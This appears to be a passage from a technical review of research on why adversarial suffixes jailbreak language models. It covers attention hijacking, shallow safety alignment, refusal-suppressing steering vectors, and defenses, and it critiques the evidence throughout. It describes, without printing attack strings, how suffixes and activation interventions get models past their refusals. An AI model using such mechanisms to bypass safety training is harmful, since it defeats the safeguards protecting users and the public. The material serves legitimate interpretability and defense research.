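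They then tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into directions that often match recognizable concepts. The rate was again 4.6%. A direction for modal verbs (such as "can" and "must") jailbroke 35 of the 100 requests, though modal verbs have no obvious connection to refusal. So when a direction with a harmless label jailbreaks a model, the labeled concept may not be the reason.

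Zhao and colleagues have no equivalent control, such as a suffix optimized on ordinary Alpaca answers with no special style. The Poem suffix partly serves as one. It came from the same procedure and, in its token form, changed harmless answers about as reliably, but it left Llama 2's refusals almost intact. Disturbance alone is therefore a poor explanation for success rates of 67.8% and 99.4%.

A more serious worry is that numbered points resemble the answers that many harmful requests call for. Someone who asks how to do something dangerous wants steps, and the Structure dataset contains step-by-step instructions wherever a prompt involves a procedure. In the paper's opening example, Llama 2 responds to a request for a racist joke with numbered steps for making one up. The suffix seems to have brought out a how-to answer even though the user hadn't asked for one.

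Zhao and colleagues suspected such a link when a suffix extracted from harmful data also produced bullet points. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) supports this suspicion, finding that harmful test requests usually contain a style phrase such as "create a list of". The Structure suffix may thus push the model toward the answer that the request already invites, while the Poem suffix pushes it elsewhere. In that case, the feature would still come from harmless data, but "give instructions" would describe it better than "use a numbered list". Numbered answers without instructions, and instructions written as prose, would help distinguish the two.

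A smaller concern is that each cell of the table comes from one suffix, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the optimization ran again. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the contrast, which appears in all three comparisons on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Zhao and colleagues selected each suffix by its training objective, not its ASR, so the selection did not directly inflate the success rates.

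The experiment also tested only two styles, so it shows that a harmless style can yield a jailbreak but gives little indication of how many would.

The evidence that ordinary users could exploit these suffixes is weaker than it looks from the table, because the 99.4% on Llama 2 and the whole result on Llama 3 come from embedding suffixes, which they can't type. Among the models with stronger safety training, the only result for a text suffix is the 67.8% on Llama-2-7B. That model dates from 2023, and all four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

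### Why a list and not a poem?

Verse can jailbreak a model when the harmful request itself is written as a poem. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests as poems and tried them on 25 models. The average attack success rate rose from 8.08% for the original requests to 43.07% for the poems. The average increase ranged from about 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 62 for DeepSeek's.

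In that experiment, the request itself was in verse, often with metaphors in place of plain wording, so a model might not have recognized what the user wanted. Bisconti and colleagues did not separate the effect of metaphor from that of meter. The Poem suffix leaves the request in plain prose and changes only the answer, so it does not hide the harm.

A list may have an advantage in the first few tokens of the answer. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations between prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and used the result as a steering vector. Without any jailbreak, this vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR on 400 harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. How-to guides aren't normally written in JSON, so a format can apparently weaken refusal without resembling the answer the user wants.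 The effect is much smaller than that of the Structure suffix, so the how-to explanation may also be partly right, but the comparison is rough because steering and suffixes work differently.

To explain the result, Xiong and colleagues split the probability of an answer *y* to a request *x* into two factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{\le k})$$

The first factor covers the opening *k* tokens and the second covers the rest, given that opening. If safety training acts mainly on the opening, a format that replaces the usual apology with a bracket may get the model past the point where it would have refused, and the model then continues the answer it has begun. Consistent with this, steering changed the token probabilities most at the start of the answer. Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moved the internal representations of harmful requests toward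 those of harmless ones, so the opening may not fully explain the effect.

The same reasoning suggests a difference between the two datasets. The Structure answers that Zhao and colleagues print all begin with the number 1, so a suffix can lower its loss on many prompts at once by making that one token very likely. Poems have no common opening, and a model can refuse more naturally in rhyme than in numbered steps.

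If this is right, the Structure extraction is closer to GCG than it looks. GCG optimizes for an opening that agrees to help, and the lists happen to supply a fixed opening that isn't a refusal. The contrast between the suffixes would depend on how the answers start, not on the general strength of a "list feature" or a "poetry feature". One could test this with poems that all open with the same word, or with structured answers that open in different ways.

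The style and the damage to refusal may also be separate effects of the same vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a vector that shortens answers but also raised the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Correcting the vector along a single direction reduced the safety problem and kept the answers short. The paper attributes such damage in general to a component that contributes little to the intended behavior.

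A Structure suffix could likewise combine a push toward lists with a separate push against refusal. The optimization did not target refusal, but neither did the procedure that produced the vector for short answers. If removing the push against refusal made the model refuse harmful requests again, while it still answered harmless ones in numbered points, then the list format would accompany the jailbreak without causing it.

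## What attack-found suffixes change in answers and activations

Zhao and colleagues also used their procedure as an attack, extracting suffixes from 1,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then added these suffixes to harmless prompts. If a jailbreak works through a strong response feature, that feature should also appear in answers about healthy living or air pollution. Some of the suffixes did have this effect. One made the model explain the causes of the Great Depression in numbered PRINT statements, like a BASIC program.

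### Programs, repetition, bullet points and stories

The suffixes were at least about as effective at jailbreaking as those from established methods. Zhao and colleagues compared them with 1,000 GCG suffixes and 5,000 from AmpleGCG, a language model that Liao and Sun trained to generate suffixes. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench for the best suffix from each method.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
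|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 76.7% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| AmpleGCG | 69.4% | 98.7% | 83.1% |
| Extraction, tokens | 77.8% | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Extraction, embeddings | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |

These are the best results out of many, so a typical suffix from any of the methods would do worse. On Llama 2, the GCG suffix and the extracted token suffix succeeded about equally often, but the answers averaged 2.94 out of 5 for harmfulness with GCG and 4.00 with extraction. GCG's narrower objective may explain the difference in harmfulness.

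To look for features, Zhao and colleagues read the answers to harmless prompts, picked out suffixes that seemed to impose a style, and then measured how often the style appeared. They describe four:

- An embedding suffix for BASIC-style programs and another for repetitive answers each produced their style in 54% to 63% of harmless answers, depending on the suffix and the judge. Both jailbroke about 90% of harmful requests.
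- A token suffix for bullet points produced them in 78.4% of Llama 2's harmless answers and jailbroke 77.8% of harmful requests.
- An embedding suffix for storytelling jailbroke 93.5% of harmful requests on Llama 2, but only 23.8% of the harmless answers told a story.

The BASIC suffix is the best evidence of the four. Chat models don't normally present history as a program, so the suffix must be responsible. The harmful answers in the training data seem unlikely to contain many BASIC programs, although Zhao and colleagues don't report checking. If they don't, the search found the style on its own.

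The bullet points are less surprising, because the harmful answers probably contained many lists that the suffix could reproduce. Many harmless prompts also invite a list, and the paper doesn't report how often the model uses bullet points on the same prompts without a suffix. The repetition might only mean that the suffix has impaired the model. One repetitive answer includes the garbled advice "Stay is to drink plenty of water."

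The story suffix is close to a counterexample, because it jailbreaks almost every request but most harmless answers produced with it lack its supposed feature. Even the 23.8% may be too high, since the automated judge was instructed to accept any answer that gave a location for a setting. The style may be stronger in harmful answers, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure that.

It is also unclear how common such styles are. Zhao and colleagues concede that not all of their suffixes visibly affected style, but they don't say how many they examined or how many did. They suggest that a suffix without a visible style might still carry a feature they failed to recognize. That could be true, since people can't see many of the features that image classifiers use. But if the lack of a visible style doesn't count against the hypothesis, the styles they found are weak support for a general claim.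 A fairer test would take a random sample of successful suffixes and have people rate the answers without knowing which prompts had a suffix.

The sample should include GCG suffixes, because Zhao and colleagues looked for styles only in suffixes from their own method. Unlike GCG, their method fits whole answers, which favors suffixes that carry a style. The experiment therefore shows that a suffix built to jailbreak can carry a strong, unrelated style, but not that GCG suffixes usually do.

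The gap between the two correlations of last hidden states was wider here than for the Structure suffix. With the BASIC suffix attached, the state correlated at 0.83 with the state for the suffix alone and at 0.17 with the state for the request alone. For the repetition suffix, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.30. (The figure's caption swaps the two labels in both the preprint and the published version, but the axes and the text support this reading.) As before, these correlations partly just reflect that the model's answer followed the suffix.

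### Strange text with orderly effects

A suffix could exploit a quirk of the model at the input and still have a general, recognizable effect deeper in the model. *Between the Bars*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes gradient-based jailbreaks this way, as "bugs" that induce "features".

The "bug" half of the claim is that the suffixes are far from any text the model normally processes. According to one reader's summary of *Between the Bars*, the jailbreak suffix was compared with a baseline made by replacing each of its tokens with that token's nearest neighbor. The model's highest next-token probabilities were much lower on the jailbreak, so it was more unusual for the model than even a string of very similar tokens.

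A clustering algorithm, run without labels for which prompts were jailbreaks, split the activations into two groups that mostly matched the jailbreaks and the baselines. The researchers also averaged the activations at the last suffix token for jailbreaks and for baselines, and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on harmful requests led it to produce harmful text without a suffix, and subtracting it made the model harder to jailbreak.

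The steering result matters more than the clusters because a vector that works without the suffix must capture part of what makes the suffix effective, whereas two sets of strings can differ in activations for reasons unrelated to refusal. But the result doesn't show what the vector represents. It might be a style, a general readiness to comply, or the refusal direction with its sign reversed. One version of the *Between the Bars* abstract adds that the attacks are semantically similar to the outputs they induce, which would give the apparent gibberish some relevant content, but it gives no figures.

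A later study appears at first to show that suffixes share particular features. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to list the most active features for each suffix. They then compared pairs of lists *A* and *B* by the Jaccard index, the share of all the listed features that appear in both:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

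Suffixes overlapped with each other by 0.36 on average and with random text by 0.09. Saiyed and colleagues concluded that attacks converge on a shared set of features, which would explain why suffixes transfer between models.

However, random texts overlap with each other by 0.33, according to the study's appendix, so suffixes are barely more alike than random texts. (The Llama model is an exception, with 0.37 for GCG suffixes and 0.28 for random text.) The low overlap of 0.09 shows that suffixes differ systematically from random text, which agrees with the clusters in *Between the Bars*. But the study doesn't name the features, so they could merely reflect which kinds of tokens GCG tends to choose.

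### A dictionary of 1,036 concepts

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) started with named concepts instead. They listed 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and had language models write 1,000 short stories for each side of each pair. For each pair, they computed a direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets of stories. These directions picked out examples of their concepts in real conversations and web text, and adding them to activations pushed answers toward the concept.

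The researchers then used a faster version of GCG to attack three open models with 620 requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, optimizing a separate suffix for each request. On AdvBench, the share of successful attacks rose from 1.5% to 56.9% for Qwen3-8B, from 6.5% to 38.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.6% to 9.8% for Gemma-2-9B. They recorded the activations at the last chat-template token before the answer and averaged them over all requests, with and without the suffixes. For a concept direction **v**, they measured the shift as

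$$\Delta c = \cos(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{request}}, \mathbf{v}) - \cos(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{request+suffix}}, \mathbf{v})$$

where **h̄** is the average activation at a given layer. Each direction points toward the desirable side of its pair in these results, so a positive value means that the suffixes moved the model toward the undesirable side.

On Qwen, all ten of the largest shifts were of this kind. They moved the model from refusing to generate abusive material toward generating it, from refusing to help with biological weapons toward helping, and from rejecting harmful requests in cipher toward fulfilling them. The model had not yet written anything, so the suffixes had changed its state before any harmful output of its own could influence it.

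The labels shouldn't be taken literally. A model that complies with AdvBench requests isn't fulfilling requests in cipher, for example, because those requests are in plain English. Qwen's top concepts all contrast holding firm with going along, so the ten shifts may largely be one shift measured ten times. Llama's list is odder, with moves from inclusive toward exclusive design, from removing barriers toward erecting them, and from guilt toward innocence, none of which has much to do with a typical harmful request. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction, and that individual readings shouldn't be taken to identify a mechanism.

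The choice of concepts also limits what the method could find. The researchers selected them for their relevance to safety and alignment, so the method was unlikely to detect a shift toward numbered lists or BASIC programs. Even so, one style pair, verbosity and terseness, ranked fourth for Llama on JailbreakBench. A dictionary with hundreds of formats and tones might produce a rather different ranking.

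A shift of this size also doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. The largest shift on AdvBench was about 0.15 for both Llama and Gemma, but the attacks succeeded almost four times as often on Llama. Cosines aren't strictly comparable between models, and the averages mix successful with failed attacks. Even so, Gemma's state moved considerably toward the undesirable concepts while the model kept refusing. The researchers also did not compare the results with those for a meaningless suffix, which would have shown how far any added text moves these readings.

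### Steering the model back

To test for causation, Scherbakov and colleagues took the five concepts that shifted most at a layer about 80% of the way through each model. They pushed the activation **x** at the last template token back toward the desirable side, using one unit direction **v** at a time:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\mathbf{v}$$

The multiplier α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. The table gives the mean StrongREJECT score (0 is harmless, 1 is fully harmful) on AdvBench with the suffixes attached. The steered results use α = 0.5 and average over either the five concept directions or three random directions.

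| Model | No steering | Concept directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

The random directions, which serve as a control, account for a fair part of the drop on Qwen. A disturbance as large as half the size of the activation can spoil a jailbreak without restoring anything in particular. The comparison is cleaner at α = 0.25, where the concept directions lowered Qwen's score to 0.215 and the random ones only to 0.482. On Gemma there was little harm to remove, so its result provides almost no evidence either way.

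Scherbakov and colleagues selected the directions using the same requests they tested on, which could make the results look somewhat better than they are. But they chose only five directions, from averages over hundreds of requests, so this overlap probably doesn't explain an effect as large as the one in Qwen.

They also steered the models on 100 harmless prompts and found almost no refusals, at most 0.6%. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction. The steering here was narrower, since it changed a single token position, but the result suggests that the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with the suffix attached, and that steering made it refuse only the harmful ones.

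Pushing the other way did much less. It raised Qwen's score from 0.527 to 0.586 at best, although more than 40% of the attacks had failed. If shifting these concepts were enough for a suffix to work, shifting them further should have made more of the failed attacks succeed. But large pushes also do general damage, which may have hidden part of the effect.

### Which came first, the style or the shift?

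A suffix may jailbreak a model by imposing a harmless style so strongly that the model doesn't refuse, or by acting directly on concepts related to safety. The BASIC suffix favors the style explanation, because a suffix that only weakened refusal wouldn't be expected to turn health tips into a program. The shifts along the concept directions seem to favor the safety explanation, but they would probably have occurred either way. A model about to write a PRINT statement isn't about to refuse, so its activations will look more like compliance even if the suffix only imposed a style.

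For the same reason, steering the model back toward refusal can't distinguish between them. The steering acts at the end of the prompt, after the suffix has had its effect, so it should restore refusals even if a style caused the model to comply.

A better test would remove the style and leave the rest of the suffix's effect alone. For the BASIC suffix, one could find a style direction **s** without using the suffix at all, by comparing activations on harmless prompts with and without an explicit instruction to answer in BASIC. This direction may overlap with the refusal direction, so the next step is to subtract the overlap:

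$$\mathbf{s}_{\perp} = \mathbf{s} - (\mathbf{s}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here **r̂** is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. One would then erase **s**<sub>⊥</sub> from the activations while the model processes harmful requests with the suffix, starting in the early layers so that any later effect on refusal can disappear too. If the model went back to refusing, the style had caused it to comply, but if it still complied, now in ordinary prose, the style was a by-product. Erasing an unrelated style in the same way would show how much of the change came from disturbing the activations at all, and harmless prompts would confirm that the model had stopped answering with programs.

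The answer may well differ between suffixes. Zhao and colleagues' suffixes had to work on many requests and fit whole answers, while each of Scherbakov and colleagues' suffixes had to produce only the opening of one answer. A style that suits every request is more useful for Zhao and colleagues' suffixes.

The safety account also needs to distinguish recognizing harm from refusing. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found largely separate features for the two in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features by about half, so recognition normally contributes to refusal. They also compared reworded requests that had jailbroken the models with blunt versions of the same requests. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker in the reworded versions and the harm features only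 10% weaker. In Gemma, the figures were 73% and 49%.

Rewording can hide the harm in a request, so these numbers don't carry over directly to suffixes. GCG did not work on either model, so Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. The same measurement on GCG suffixes would still be informative. The harm signal should survive while refusal fades if a style crowds out refusal, but both should fade if the suffix makes the request seem innocent. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

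However, a suffix can't weaken the harm signal everywhere. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the suffix can't change the activations at the request's tokens, which come before it. The information about the request in those activations remains, and the suffix can only change how much of it reaches the tokens just before the answer.

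## Cutting and restoring the flow of attention from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether suffixes work by changing what the chat-template tokens take in through attention. They blocked parts of this attention flow in successful jailbreaks, and copied what it carried into prompts where the jailbreak had failed.

### Blocking one route at a time

In each layer, a token *i* gives a score *s<sub>ij</sub>* to itself and to every earlier token *j*. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

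$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Attention knockout sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity. This makes their weights zero, so token *i* can no longer attend to token *j*. The prompt text stays the same.

The suffix can influence the answer in two ways. The tokens of the answer can read the suffix directly, or they can read the template tokens, which have already read the suffix. Knockout can separate these routes:

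1. Take 1,000 attacks in which a suffix jailbroke the model.
2. Mask one route, such as the one from the suffix to the template tokens, and leave the others open.
3. Let the model answer again, and count the share of attacks that now fail.
4. Reopen the route and repeat with a different one.

When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, the model nearly always went back to refusing. The answer tokens could still attend to the suffix directly, but that was not enough to sustain the jailbreak. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because a damaged model would be more likely to write nonsense than to refuse.

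Masking the suffix also raises the attention weights on the other tokens, however, because the weights must still add up to 1. Suppose a template token puts 0.6 of its attention on the suffix, 0.1 on the request and 0.3 on everything else. With the suffix masked, the weight on the request rises to 0.25 and the weight on everything else to 0.75. Knockout therefore removes the suffix's contribution and increases the request's, so the result doesn't show whether the suffix worked by adding something that favors compliance, by drawing attention away from the request, or both.

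The researchers also ran the knockout on answers that already opened with agreement, and the attacks usually still failed. The suffix therefore does more than produce such an opening, even though that is all GCG optimizes it to do. Every token of the answer can attend to the template tokens, so any information the suffix has added there can keep affecting the answer well after the first few words.

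### Copying the attention outputs

Knockout shows that this route is necessary for the jailbreaks. Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to test whether the information carried along this route is enough to cause a jailbreak.

Researchers used 300 matched pairs of prompts, each with one that jailbroke the model and one that didn't. For each pair, they recorded the attention outputs (the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream) at the template tokens during the successful run. They then ran the failed prompt and replaced its attention outputs at those tokens with the recorded ones. Most of the failed prompts became jailbreaks.

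This changes only the information that a few template tokens have taken in from the rest of the prompt. The failed prompt keeps its own suffix, and the answer tokens can still attend to that suffix directly. So in most cases the answer tokens don't need to attend to the successful suffix, provided that the template tokens hold the right information.

However, the patch copies everything that attention delivered to those tokens, including what came from the request and other template tokens. It doesn't isolate the suffix's contribution or identify what the copied vectors represent, so it could succeed whether the suffix induces a style that crowds out refusal or suppresses refusal directly.

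### Deriving the dominance score

To measure how much comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues divided the attention output into contributions from each part of the prompt. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel with their own weights. For a template token *i*, the attention output is a sum over heads *h* and tokens *j*:

$$\mathbf{y}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \mathbf{c}_{ij}, \qquad \mathbf{c}_{ij} = \sum_h \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}\, \mathbf{x}_j$$

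Here **x**<sub>j</sub> is the vector at token *j* as it enters the attention component, and *W<sup>h</sup>* is the matrix that head *h* applies to it. The vector **c**<sub>ij</sub> is therefore token *j*'s total contribution to token *i* in that layer.

These contributions are vectors, and some may partly cancel others, so comparing their lengths would be misleading. A better comparison is how far each one points the same way as the total. Taking the dot product of both sides with **y**<sub>i</sub> and dividing by its squared length gives

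$$1 = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\mathbf{c}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{y}_i\rVert^2}$$

The dominance score of one part of the prompt is the sum of these terms over its tokens. The scores for all the parts add up to 1.

Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers:

| Part of the prompt | Contribution | Dot product with the total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (1, −1) | 4 | 0.05 |
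| Suffix | (6, 2) | 56 | 0.70 |
| Everything else | (1, 3) | 20 | 0.25 |
| Total | (8, 4) | 80 | 1.00 |

The suffix supplies 70% of what the template token takes in, and the request supplies only 5%. A share can be negative if a contribution points against the total.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six types of suffix, ranging from those found by GCG to plain requests for a particular format. The comparison matters because any text after a request takes some share of the attention, so a high share alone wouldn't set GCG suffixes apart. The GCG suffixes' share was roughly 1.5 times as large as that of the other types, while the request's share shrank. The researchers call this hijacking and found it was stronger in more universal suffixes.

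The score improves on the correlation of last hidden states because it traces influence to its source within a layer instead of comparing separate runs. Like the correlation, though, it can miss a small contribution that refusal depends on. Suppose refusal in the example depends on the first number minus the second. The total is then 8 − 4 = 4, and the request supplies 1 − (−1) = 2, which is half of the total even though the request's overall share is only 5%.

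### Why plain formatting requests don't hijack

The comparison of suffix types casts doubt on the idea that a harmless style can dominate a request. Someone who asks for numbered points wants the same format that Zhao and colleagues' Structure suffix imposes, but plain formatting requests did not hijack attention. If the style alone were strong enough to dominate, asking for it in ordinary words should have had more effect.

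The difference may come from optimization. A model can follow a plain formatting request because it understands the words, without giving the request an outsized share of attention. A search program scores a suffix only on how likely it makes the target text, and a suffix that outweighs the rest of the prompt will probably score well. So the style may determine what the suffix makes the model do, while optimization may make the suffix hard for the rest of the prompt to override.

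Optimization can't fully explain the jailbreaks either, since the Poem suffix came from the same procedure and hardly ever jailbroke Llama 2. An optimized suffix also seems to need a style that leads away from refusal.

One could test this by measuring dominance scores on harmful requests for plain and optimized versions of two suffixes, one asking for numbered points and the other for verse. If the optimized verse suffix hijacked attention as strongly as the optimized list suffix and the model still refused, strong hijacking would not be enough for a jailbreak. If it didn't hijack attention, one would need to explain why it controls harmless answers so well but loses that control when the request is harmful. A fifth suffix, optimized to reproduce ordinary answers with no special style, would show how much hijacking comes from optimization alone.

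The attention results so far support a narrower version of the dominant-feature idea. A suffix can outweigh the request in what the model takes in just before it answers, and this helps cause the jailbreak. It remains unclear whether a recognizable style gives the suffix this influence, because GCG suffixes hijacked attention without being optimized for any style.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation that doesn't depend on suffixes for why a few template tokens can determine whether a long answer will be harmful. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer, and they called this shallow safety alignment.

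To measure it, they compared chat models with their base models, which have had no safety training. They gave both models a harmful request *x* and the beginning of a harmful answer *y*, and compared their predictions for the token at position *k*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat model and the base model was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

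A few tokens can be enough to make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests in a test set called HEx-PHI. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model has already learned from ordinary text that detailed instructions seldom follow an apology, so safety training can prevent most harmful answers by making the apology likely.

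Training gives the model little reason to learn to refuse later in an answer. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes answers that the model writes itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would have followed. In the extreme case, the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0 and the rest has probability 1 given that token. The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so the model appears perfectly safe until something gets it past the first token.

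This explains why GCG can optimize for only the opening of the answer. It also fits the patching result, since changing the model's state just before the answer should be enough if the first few tokens determine most of what follows.

Shallow alignment is a matter of degree, so it can be consistent with the knockout result, in which the model usually refused even when its answer already opened with agreement. When Qi and colleagues supplied Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0% of the time. The attack therefore failed roughly half the time even with a harmful start. Many attacks would likewise be expected to fail when the answer opens with agreement but has lost the suffix's influence, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and openings. A suffix that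 keeps acting through the template tokens presumably helps in the cases where the opening alone would have failed.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether deeper alignment would protect a model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. The training also included harmless examples, which kept the model's ordinary answers largely unchanged. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

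| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The drop in GCG's success supports the view that suffixes exploit shallow alignment. But after the training, GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, even though a harmful opening had become almost useless to an attacker. If a suffix only produced the opening, it should have become about as useless. Like the knockout result, this suggests that suffixes have some further effect. However, the training examples resembled attacks that supply an opening more than they resembled suffix attacks, which may account for part of the gap.

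More recent training methods affect tokens later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Averaged over positions 20 to 100 and three models, the score was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged one. The models trained with the staged method were also more resistant when the opening of an answer was supplied to them.

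The template tokens may have a special role. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's answer into the middle of an answer. A simple linear classifier could then tell harmful from harmless answers much better from the activations at the inserted tokens than from those at the last token of the answer. An inserted line break worked far less well, so the benefit depends on which tokens are inserted. The separation also improved as the answer grew longer. The information needed to recognize a harmful answer is evidently present throughout, but clearest at the tokens that come before a reply. If the model mainly assesses safety at these tokens, a suffix can do the most damage there.

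### What happens to the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked at the same process from the request's side. They measured how much attention the last token before the answer gives to the harmful request, *p*, and compared its value during the attack with its value for the bare request:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{during}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

They computed this for every head in every layer as GCG searched for a suffix. In Gemma-2-9B, the median fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The other three models they tested showed the same pattern.

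Attention weights add up to 1, so adding any text will probably draw some weight away from the request. That could account for the drop from 1 to the starting value of 0.8. The suffix did not get longer during the search, so the further drop to 0.3 must come from the particular tokens that the search chose.

Other jailbreaks gave similar results. AutoDAN produces readable prompts that surround the request with a story or instructions, and many-shot jailbreaking puts a series of invented dialogues before it. Hu and colleagues took the text that these attacks and GCG add to a request and replaced random parts of it with a placeholder. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. This is only a correlation, because restoring the text restores everything that makes the attack work, and the loss of attention could be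 a side effect. Since other jailbreaks also reduce attention to the request, low attention isn't distinctive of suffixes, let alone of suffixes that carry a style.

The attention rate uses only the weights *α*, while the dominance score also includes the vectors they multiply. A token can receive a large weight but contribute a short vector, so losing attention doesn't necessarily mean losing as much influence. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, draw heavy attention, and *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* links them to the success of suffixes.

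Both studies suggest that the request fades, but Yin, Han and Li (2026) found in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that its harmfulness can remain visible. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several kinds of attack, including GCG. They kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the attack, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 out of about 10,000 attack samples.

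For each attention head, they measured how much its output at the end of the prompt contributed to the refusal direction. Some heads, mostly in early layers, contributed much less under attack than on plain harmful requests. Others, mostly in middle layers, contributed more, so the middle layers still carried a substantial refusal signal while the model was complying.

Intervening on just eight of the weakened heads made the model comply more than 95% of the time with requests it had always refused, without any attack text. Yin and colleagues point out that suppressing these heads is therefore enough to bypass refusal, but that real attacks may also work in other ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) likewise found that the eight most safety-relevant heads in Llama 2 had less combined influence under jailbreak prompts, and that different attacks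 weakened different heads.

Yin and colleagues traced the effect to individual tokens and found that the text added by the attack suppressed the early heads. This fits the view that the suffix actively works against refusal and doesn't merely distract the model from the request. But the same text made the middle-layer heads respond more strongly, so part of the surviving signal may be a response to the attack text rather than information retained from the request. The researchers also defined the middle-layer group as heads that respond more under attack, which makes finding some less surprising. Removing these heads substantially weakened the signal in the middle layers, which is stronger evidence.

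These findings are compatible with hijacking. A dominance score compares the suffix with everything else that reaches a token, whereas Yin and colleagues measured a single direction. As in the invented example, a suffix can supply most of what reaches a token without erasing the refusal signal. In that case, whether the model complies depends on whether the suffix interferes with the particular heads and directions that turn a recognition of harm into a refusal, not simply on whether it outweighs the request.

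### Weakening the strongest contributions

If a few unusually strong contributions cause the jailbreak, weakening them should stop it with little harm to ordinary answers. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with a method they call hijacking suppression. While the model processes a prompt, the method finds the top 1% of contributions from the user's input to the template tokens and scales them down. This doesn't require identifying where the request ends and a suffix begins.

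The attack success rate fell from about 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, while scores on tests of general ability fell by about 2 points or less. The small drop in ability matters because a method that badly damaged the model would also stop jailbreaks. It suggests that ordinary answers don't depend much on contributions of this strength. The attacks that still succeeded may work through weaker contributions, or the scaling may have left enough of the strong ones for the attack to work.

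Hu and colleagues proposed a different defense, called Attention Sharpening. It divides the attention scores by a temperature *T* below 1 before the softmax, which concentrates the weight on the tokens that already have the highest scores. They tested it on attacks that had all succeeded against the undefended models. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked. As a measure of quality, it also gives the percentage of answers to harmless prompts that GPT-4 preferred to an older model's answers.

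| Model | Attacks still working | Answer quality without defense | Answer quality with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.50 | 78.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.13 | 75.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.83 | 84.35 |
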